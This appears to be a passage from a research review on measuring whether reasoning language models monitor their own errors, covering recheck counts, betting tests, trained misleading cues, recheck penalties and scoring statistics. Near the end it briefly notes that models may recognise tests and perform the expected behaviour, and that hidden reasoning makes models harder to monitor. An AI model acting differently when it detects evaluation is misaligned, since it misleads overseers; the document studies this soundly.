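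A model could recheck more and bet less whenever a question looks hard, so a link between rechecks and low bets across questions isn't enough to show self-monitoring. The model should therefore attempt each question perhaps 20 times. If it monitors itself, attempts with a recheck would be wrong more often than other attempts at the same question, and the model would bet less on them.

The main weakness is that the model can read its own trace before it bets, and it may bet low just because it sees "wait" three times. To test this, researchers could delete the rechecks from some traces before asking for the bet, leaving the calculations intact, and insert idle rechecks into others. If bets depend on these markers, deleting them should raise the bets and inserting them should lower the bets. If bets stay low after the rechecks are deleted, something other than the markers must be responsible.

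Asking a model to bet can also prompt it to reason more. When Moran and Whiting asked reasoning models whether they could solve a maths problem, the models often tried to solve it before replying, and their confidence then reflected how the attempt had gone. A bet that follows such an attempt could agree with an earlier recheck because both came from working through the problem. Researchers should therefore require the bet to be a single number, given without any reasoning first.

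The size of a model's bet can indicate how likely the bet is to be correct. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), bets of at least 40,000 fictional coins were correct about 99% of the time, and small bets were much less reliable. No study seems to have compared such bets with rechecks.

However, models often respond poorly to payoffs that a prompt describes. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining earns nothing. A model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least

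λ / (1 + λ)

which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found almost no change in how often models abstained. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode had an average stated confidence of 76%. Its decisions matched the best policy for its own confidence only 12% of the time.

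Such a model might still bet more on right answers than on wrong ones, so researchers should measure that difference rather than whether the bets earn the most points. Another solution is to tell the model what to do at each level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues instructed models to abstain below a stated confidence, and the models' abstentions changed with the threshold. These models didn't write out their reasoning, so the method may work differently for reasoning models.

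Delegation is an alternative to betting, but Ackerman found that some models in the Delegate Game rarely deferred to a teammate, even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. If a model almost never delegates, its choices vary too little to test whether they agree with its rechecks.

Confidence may also mean different things in different domains. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual and arithmetic questions correctly. The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but further away they followed consistency, or how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong. For one model on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often confident about questions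 on which it kept choosing the same wrong answer.

Rechecks and bets could therefore agree in a new domain because both respond to indecision. Indecision would still be a useful private signal, but it would miss errors that the model makes every time, so the test should include some questions that it consistently gets wrong. If the model bets high on these and doesn't recheck them, it is monitoring only how settled its answer is.

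### A feature that stops predicting error

Ferrigno and colleagues' monkeys bet more on high-contrast drawings, although they remembered them no better. The contrast had never been a guide to accuracy in that task. With a model, researchers could create a misleading cue deliberately, by first making it informative:

1. Find out which maths problems a small reasoning model usually fails.
2. Add an irrelevant opening sentence about the weather to 90% of those problems and to 10% of the ones it usually solves.
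3. Check that the sentence itself doesn't affect accuracy, by giving the model the same problems with and without it.
4. Train the model on the problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers.
5. Stop training, and test the model on new problems with the weather sentence added at random.

If the model has learned to recheck when it sees the weather sentence, it should keep rechecking after the sentence stops being informative. If it relies on an internal signal of error, the sentence should not affect whether it rechecks.

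The model might well do both, as monkeys and people seem to. Suppose it rechecks 60% of wrong steps and 40% of correct ones in problems with the weather sentence, and 40% and 20% in problems without it. Being wrong then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a recheck, and the weather sentence adds another 20. The test can therefore measure how much each contributes.

Researchers should train a second model with the link reversed, so that the weather sentence goes with easy problems. If the sentence makes the first model recheck more and the second recheck less, the cause must be the trained link, not something about weather. No animal experiment offers quite this control. Stopping the training before breaking the link also prevents the model from unlearning the cue during the test, as a monkey could.

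This test can show that reinforcement learning can make rechecks depend on a surface feature, but not that existing models learned to recheck that way. A link as strong as 90% to 10% is unusual, so the result could exaggerate how much models rely on weaker cues in ordinary training. A positive result would make the cue account more plausible, but researchers would still need to look for such cues in released models.

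Training could also remove the behavior the test is meant to measure. The small model that Kou and colleagues trained stopped writing "wait" altogether. It would be safer to start with a recipe such as OLMo-3's, which kept rechecks and made them more common.

The new problems should include some unlike those in training, because a model might follow the weather sentence in familiar types of problem and rely on something else in others. Yax and colleagues saw a similar limit in their models, which learned to predict accuracy only near the training data.

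### A price on rechecking

When looking into the tubes took more effort, Call's apes mostly gave up the looks they didn't need. A model can face a similar choice if each recheck costs something. Let *p* be the chance that a step is wrong, *r* the chance that rechecking a wrong step repairs it, and *V* the value of a correct answer. If a recheck never spoils a correct step, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *V* > price

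Suppose a correct answer is worth one point and a recheck repairs half of the errors it examines. Rechecking a step with a 40% chance of being wrong gains 0.20 points on average, and rechecking one with a 2% chance gains 0.01. If each recheck deducts 0.05 points, the model should keep the first recheck and drop the second. On the cue account, it would drop rechecks in problems that look easy, whether the steps within them are right or wrong. On the habit account, it would drop about the same proportion of rechecks everywhere.

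The simplest way to impose a penalty is to state it in the prompt. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a stated penalty for asking an expert. Seven open-weight models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or use the expert's answer, and a correct answer from either source earned one point. At the largest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with at most −0.5 points, less than it would get for answering wrongly itself. The models still asked on 21% to 94% of trials.

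A small penalty for waiting often made the models request help more. When the penalty rose from 0 to 0.1 points, four of the models increased their requests by 12 to 14 percentage points. In five, merely mentioning that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no penalty, increased requests by between 0.7 and 23 percentage points. A penalty may therefore work partly as a reminder that help is available, and a sentence such as "each recheck costs 0.05 points" might similarly increase rechecks.

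All seven models asked the expert more often when their confidence was low, but they didn't cut needless requests first when asking carried a penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 points per request, Qwen3-32B asked on 84% of the questions in its most confident tenth, where almost none of the requests were worth the penalty. You et al. also tested separately whether the models could calculate when to ask. The models could almost always pick the larger of two numbers, but when given the expert's accuracy and the penalty, they chose the better action only 59–69% of the time. A model might therefore have useful information about its errors and still respond badly to a penalty because it can't work out when asking is worthwhile.

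The problem extends beyond these seven models. In a wider comparison of 46 models, 16 clearly asked for help on more than half of the questions even at the highest cost.

Reinforcement learning could subtract a small amount from the reward for each recheck, so the model wouldn't have to calculate anything. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) describes training of this kind, with one penalty for reflection and another for length. The reflection penalty depends on how complex the problem is, which may save tokens but builds an outside judgement about where rechecks are needed into the training. A test of monitoring should penalize every recheck equally and record which ones the model still makes.

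Penalizing the checks themselves would be better than suppressing the words that signal them, although identifying checks requires a judge whose labels people have verified. Ding and colleagues made words such as "wait" and "hmm" less likely while a small model was writing, which saved about 1,000 tokens per response with little loss of accuracy. But they applied the same penalty from outside the model at every point, so the model couldn't learn which rechecks were worth keeping. Penalizing the words during training would also leave a loophole, because a model could keep checking without them.

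The predicted pattern would add little evidence of monitoring in a model whose rechecks already track errors. If a penalty for rechecking raised the trained OLMo-3's threshold by half a standard deviation, its hit rate for planted errors would fall from 73.7% to about 55%, and its false-alarm rate from 25.4% to about 12%. Needless rechecks would fall by about half and needed ones by about a quarter, although the model would be no better at telling errors from correct steps. The penalty would instead test control, by showing whether the model rechecks less readily when rechecking is penalized.

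The main weakness, as in the experiments with apes, is that a public cue could guide the choice. For example, a model can decide when to recheck by spotting a wrong sum in the text. Combining the penalty for rechecking with the comparison between the two copies would help. If each copy skipped rechecks mainly on the facts it had learned, the wording of the question couldn't explain which rechecks it kept.

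### What doesn't carry over from animals

Unlike monkeys, language models have learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe being unsure, so they can write a convincing account of doubt by adapting one from their training data. Ackerman calls them "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports" for this reason. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) similarly argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model can express caution and humility, for example by writing "I may be wrong", and still be badly calibrated. All five tests therefore measure when a recheck appears, not how sincere it sounds.

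Payoffs also work differently for models. A hungry monkey wants food and can learn from it without understanding a description of the rewards, whereas points in a prompt are only more text to a model. The reward in reinforcement learning is closer to food because it changes what the model does later. If stated rewards or penalties don't affect a model's choices, that is therefore weak evidence that it has no signal of error. Training may never have taught it to act on such descriptions.

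Models do have advantages as subjects. Researchers can copy a model and give the copies different knowledge, as in the first test. They can also restart a model from the same sentence in the same solution 100 times and count how often it writes "wait" next. An animal can't face the same moment twice, so animal researchers compare trials that may differ in ways they can't see.

Resetting a model also removes a problem that occupied animal researchers for years. An animal can learn during an experiment which trials end in a timeout, which is why Smith and others delayed the feedback. A model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The learning that could explain its rechecks happened earlier, in training, and delaying feedback during the test does nothing about that. (If many trials share one conversation, as in the Delegate Game, the model can still learn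 from the earlier ones.)

Even 10,000 solutions from one model are data from a single subject. They can show very precisely how that model behaves, as a long experiment can with one monkey, but not whether another training run with the same recipe would produce the same behaviour. For the two tests that involve teaching facts or cues, researchers should repeat the training several times and treat each run as one subject.

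Finally, a model may have read about the experiments. Descriptions of Hampton's memory tests and Kornell's betting tasks are widely available, and a model that recognises one could produce the behaviour that psychologists hope to see. It might bet low on hard-looking questions or drop its checks on easy ones. Napa and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend generating new scenarios automatically, so that models can't rely on familiar tests. It would also help to leave words such as "metacognition" out of the prompts, and not to tell the model that anyone is counting its rechecks.

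Some results would be hard to fake even for a model trained on every paper on the subject. Copy B couldn't infer from the behavior of Hampton's monkeys that it had never learned how far Orvelle is from Dask. To recheck that problem more often than copy A does, copy B would need some information about what it does and doesn't know. General knowledge of which questions people find hard and a habit of sounding careful couldn't explain the difference, because both copies would share them.

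## How should such tests be scored?

The best unit of observation for scoring these tests is a single reasoning step. Each step is either right or wrong and gives the model a chance to recheck, whereas a whole trace may contain several errors and several rechecks.

However, steps from the same problem are not independent. If a problem is confusing, the model may make several mistakes in it and also recheck often. With *m* steps per problem and a correlation of *r* between steps from the same problem, *n* steps are worth only about

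*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. At 100 steps per problem and a correlation of just 0.05, 10,000 steps are worth about 1,700. Kou and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated the uncertainty of d'. They repeatedly drew random samples of whole problems, rather than of single test items, and measured how much the result varied.

### A regression for rechecks

A logistic regression can compare wrong steps with correct ones while holding other features constant:

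log-odds of a recheck = α + β × error + γ × surface difficulty + δ × position

The log-odds are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that the model rechecks the step. "Error" is 1 for a wrong step and 0 for a correct one. Surface difficulty covers features a reader can measure without checking the work, such as the length of the step or the size of its numbers. Position is how far into the trace the step is. Each problem has its own α, which accounts for whatever its steps share, such as the topic and the wording of the question.

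The error coefficient, β, compares a wrong step with a correct one that looks equally hard and comes at the same point in the same problem. The odds of a recheck are e^β times as high for the wrong step. If β is 1.1, the odds triple, so a 20% chance of a recheck for the correct step becomes a 43% chance for the wrong one, and a 5% chance becomes 14%.

The first section described a model that rechecked 70% of steps in hard-looking problems and 20% in easy-looking ones, whether or not the steps were wrong. A regression with only the error term would give that model a β of 1.25, because its odds of rechecking are 3.5 times as high for wrong steps. Once the regression includes how hard the problem looks, β is 0. The error term therefore has to improve on predictions made from the surface features alone. Researchers can test this by fitting the regression with and without the error term on some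 of the traces for each problem, then comparing how well the two versions predict rechecks in the remaining traces.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also included a term for each problem in their regression, but they used shifts to predict whether the final answer was right. A model that rechecked all its errors but could not fix them would look bad in that analysis. Using errors to predict rechecks instead separates the model's ability to detect errors from its ability to fix them.

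Their results also show how rare events can distort a regression estimate. In crossword traces with low entropy, the coefficient for a shift was −28.83, with more than 46,000 zeros after the decimal point in its p-value. Apparently no trace with a shift was correct in this group, so the best-fitting coefficient was minus infinity and the software stopped at an arbitrary large negative number. The same could happen if a model almost never rechecks. Researchers can use regression that pulls extreme estimates towards zero, and should state how many rechecks the estimate is based on.

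The choice of surface features can bias β in either direction. If researchers leave out a cue that the model uses, β may include that cue's effect. The most useful control to add would be a capable second model's estimate of how likely the step is to be wrong, because a positive β would then point to information that the second model had missed. But controlling for a word such as "perhaps" could hide real monitoring, since the model may have written the word because it detected a likely error. The regression should also include whether the model has just rechecked, since one "wait" makes another more likely.

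### Measures of confidence

A recheck either happens or doesn't, but a bet or a confidence rating can take many values. Psychologists call the answer to a task a type-1 response and a judgement about that answer a type-2 response. The simplest type-2 measures depend heavily on how hard the task is. Suppose a model says it is sure of 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, on four tasks of different difficulty. In the table, confidence agrees with accuracy if the model is sure and right or unsure and wrong:

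| Answers right | Confidence agrees with accuracy | Correlation | d' for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.41 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.28 | 1.09 |
| 98% | 80% | 0.14 | 1.09 |

The model separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on every task. Yet as accuracy increases across tasks, the correlation rises and then falls, because it is limited when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Agreement keeps rising, because the model is sure of 80% of its right answers but unsure of only 60% of its wrong ones.

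Real models show the same discrepancy. Park and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's reports of what it knew matched its success on 90.7% of trivia questions. This was a higher rate than that of GPT 5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Gemini had the lowest d' of the three. Gemini answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored even higher by claiming to know every answer.

The area under the type-2 curve avoids this problem. Researchers count an answer as "sure" if its confidence is above a threshold, then plot the share of right answers counted as sure against the share of wrong answers counted as sure. Lowering the threshold traces out a curve. The area under it is the same AUC that researchers use for probes, applied to confidence.

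This area does not depend directly on the proportion of wrong answers, but it still tends to be larger on easier tasks. For example, an observer might have noisy impressions of tones, like the earlier learner, and be more or less confident depending on how far each impression lies from the boundary. When it gets an easy tone wrong, its impression is usually close to the boundary, so its confidence is low. If it used all its evidence, its area would be 0.66 with a d' of 1 for the tones, 0.80 with a d' of 2, and 0.90 with a d' of 3.

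Meta-d' is designed to correct for this. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need on the task itself to produce the observed confidence ratings. Its ratio to the actual d', meta-d'/d', is 1 for the tone observer at all three levels. A ratio below 1 means the ratings reflect only some of the evidence behind the answers, while a ratio above 1 means they also reflect something else, such as evidence that arrived after the answer.

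### What these measures show in language models

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, compared the two measures in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With at least 10,000 trials for each model and task, meta-d'/d' ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, below the ideal value of 1.

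The area under the type-2 curve mostly reflected how easy the tasks were, and had a correlation of 0.9 with d'. In one comparison, DeepSeek had a larger area when judging positive and negative sentences than Mistral had when judging speech and writing, but a smaller meta-d'/d'.

One weakness of meta-d' is that it was designed for tasks with two possible answers, whereas most maths problems are open-ended. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains why treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options fails. Researchers would be calculating d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio of meta-d' to d' would be near 1 however well the model monitored itself.

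The standard method also assumes two bell curves of equal width. In Cacioli's data, the spread of confidence for wrong answers ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 times the spread for right ones, depending on the model. Servajean and Servajean say that the ratio of meta-d' to d' can still vary with task performance and general confidence, although they cite a comparison by Rahnev that found it a good default. The ratio is also unstable when d' is small. If d' is 0.1, an error of 0.05 in meta-d' changes the ratio by 0.5.

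For open-ended questions, Cacioli instead measured how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right, as a fraction of that uncertainty. Confidence was the average log-probability of the words in the answer. On trivia, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on this measure, and their areas under the type-2 curve were 0.76 to 0.85.

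Confidence was useful in practice even for the lowest-scoring model, Gemma 2. Keeping only the half of its answers with the highest confidence raised its accuracy from 62.7% to 80.1%. For the highest-scoring model, a version of Llama 3, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%. The measure does not assume bell curves, but it does depend on accuracy. The invented model in the table above would score 0.12 at 50% accuracy and 0.08 at 98%.

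*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4 with 87 people on 60 questions about Japan. People's accuracy fell from 73% on two-option questions to 52% on open-ended ones, and their confidence fell from 72% to 56%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87% to 78%, but its confidence fell only from 95% to 93%. The paper also reports that people had higher and more stable type-2 sensitivity than GPT-4.

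GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the comparison treats 87 runs of one model as if they were 87 people. In each run, GPT-4 also got only two or three of the 20 two-option questions wrong, which is very few errors for estimating an area.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe models' metacognitive sensitivity as generally weak to moderate. They cite work by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning traces improved performance but made self-assessment less accurate. How much this result reveals about monitoring depends on the measure. Higher task accuracy alone can lower a correlation, but it would usually increase the area under the type-2 curve.

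### Choices that can reverse a result

The method of counting rechecks can change both the size and the direction of a trend. During OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, "wait" became about 2.5 times as common per token. Words on the list that DeepSeek used became 1.9 times as common, and those on a list from another project, SimpleRL-Zoo, 5.6 times. Yet revisions fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences when counted by Kou and colleagues' main AI judge, a trend that human labels contradicted. Using several methods helps guard against this. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro repeated their accuracy comparison using three ways of detecting shifts, including a word list and an AI judge, and reached the same conclusion each time.

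Temperature can matter even more. Over training, OLMo-3's use of "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0, and from 5.1 to 76.5 at 0.6, where 29% of the final model's responses hit the length limit. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's crosswords, temperature affected the direction of the result. With the problem held constant, traces with a shift had a small, statistically insignificant advantage across four temperatures, but at 0.7 they were 3.1 points less accurate.

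Length limits can make rechecking look harmful when it isn't. Suppose 80% of finished traces are right, however many rechecks they contain, but the limit cuts off 20% of traces with many rechecks and 10% of those with few. If researchers count unfinished traces as wrong, accuracy is 64% with many rechecks and 72% with few. Leaving out unfinished traces would remove this gap, but it would also discard many of the longest and hardest attempts. Researchers should report accuracy with and without unfinished traces.

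Labelling steps by the final answer is a more serious mistake. Suppose a model writes 100 traces of 10 steps each, and 50 of the traces contain one wrong step. The model rechecks all 50 wrong steps and nothing else, and repairs 40 of them:

| Label | "Wrong" steps rechecked | "Correct" steps rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Each step checked separately | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 950 (0%) |
| Every step takes the label of the final answer | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 900 (4%) |

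The model detects its errors perfectly, but its d' is only about 0.4 when the labels are based on final answers, because every successful repair then counts as a false alarm.

Researchers should label both whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether its result is true. In the counting example, a model that keeps the 25 may then add its numbers correctly but still reach a wrong total, 52. Labelers should not see the text after the step they are judging, because a "wait" there would suggest that the step was wrong.

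Automatic scoring can introduce further errors. In earlier versions of Cacioli's study, the scoring program missed correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, rejecting 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Fixing this raised Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and moved its confidence score from first to third among the four models. In the earlier versions, the models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by how informative their confidence was. After the correction, the rank correlation between the two was −0.80 on one set of questions and 0 on the other.

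Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), so some rechecks may leave no text to score.

### A reporting standard

Before collecting data, researchers should publish their predictions, word list, temperature, length limit and the number of sentences within which a recheck counts. Kou and colleagues registered several predictions that turned out to be wrong, which makes it harder to suspect them of choosing an analysis to fit their expectations. Cacioli registered meta-d'/d' as the measure but replaced it after finding that it did not suit open-ended questions. Readers can see that change because the original plan was registered.

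People should label a random sample of steps and rechecks from every checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), because an AI judge may make more mistakes on some checkpoints than on others. If about 16% of sentences are revisions, people need to label roughly 570 sentences to estimate that share to within 3 percentage points.

Results should also be reported separately for each checkpoint. OLMo-3's use of "wait" peaked at 17.0 per 1,000 tokens before falling to 12.4, so results from a single checkpoint can misrepresent the trend. Pooling checkpoints can be more misleading. Suppose that early in training a model gets 40% of its steps wrong and rechecks 10% of all steps at random. Later it gets 10% wrong and rechecks 40% at random. With 1,000 steps from each stage, the pooled data show rechecks after 16% of wrong steps and 28% of correct ones. The model seems to avoid rechecking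 its errors, although at both stages it rechecked steps regardless of whether they were wrong.

Finally, researchers should run a simulated cue-follower through the same analysis. Models without metacognition showed that animals could meet the standard criteria by following cues, and a simulation can provide the same check here:

1. Take the real steps, with their errors and surface features.
2. Fit a rule that predicts the model's rechecks from surface features alone, in as much detail as possible.
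3. Use the rule to generate simulated rechecks for the same steps.
4. Run the full analysis on them and record β.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the results with the real model's β.

This is stricter than randomly shuffling the confidence scores, which Cacioli did to test for chance results. Shuffling removes every link between confidence and correctness, including those that come from visible difficulty, so it tests only whether the two are related at all.

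The cue-follower is most useful when it responds to finer details than the regression includes. Suppose the regression treats 2,000 steps as equally hard, but the cue-follower can tell two kinds apart, with 1,000 steps of each. In the first kind, 10% of the steps are wrong, and the cue-follower rechecks 30% of them all. In the second, 40% are wrong, and it rechecks 60% of them all. Overall, it rechecks 54% of wrong steps and 42% of correct ones, which gives a β of about 0.48. A reasoning model with a β of 0.5 on those steps would therefore provide almost no evidence of monitoring. Researchers can also simulate a model that does detect its errors, with a known β, to check that the analysis would find a real signal.
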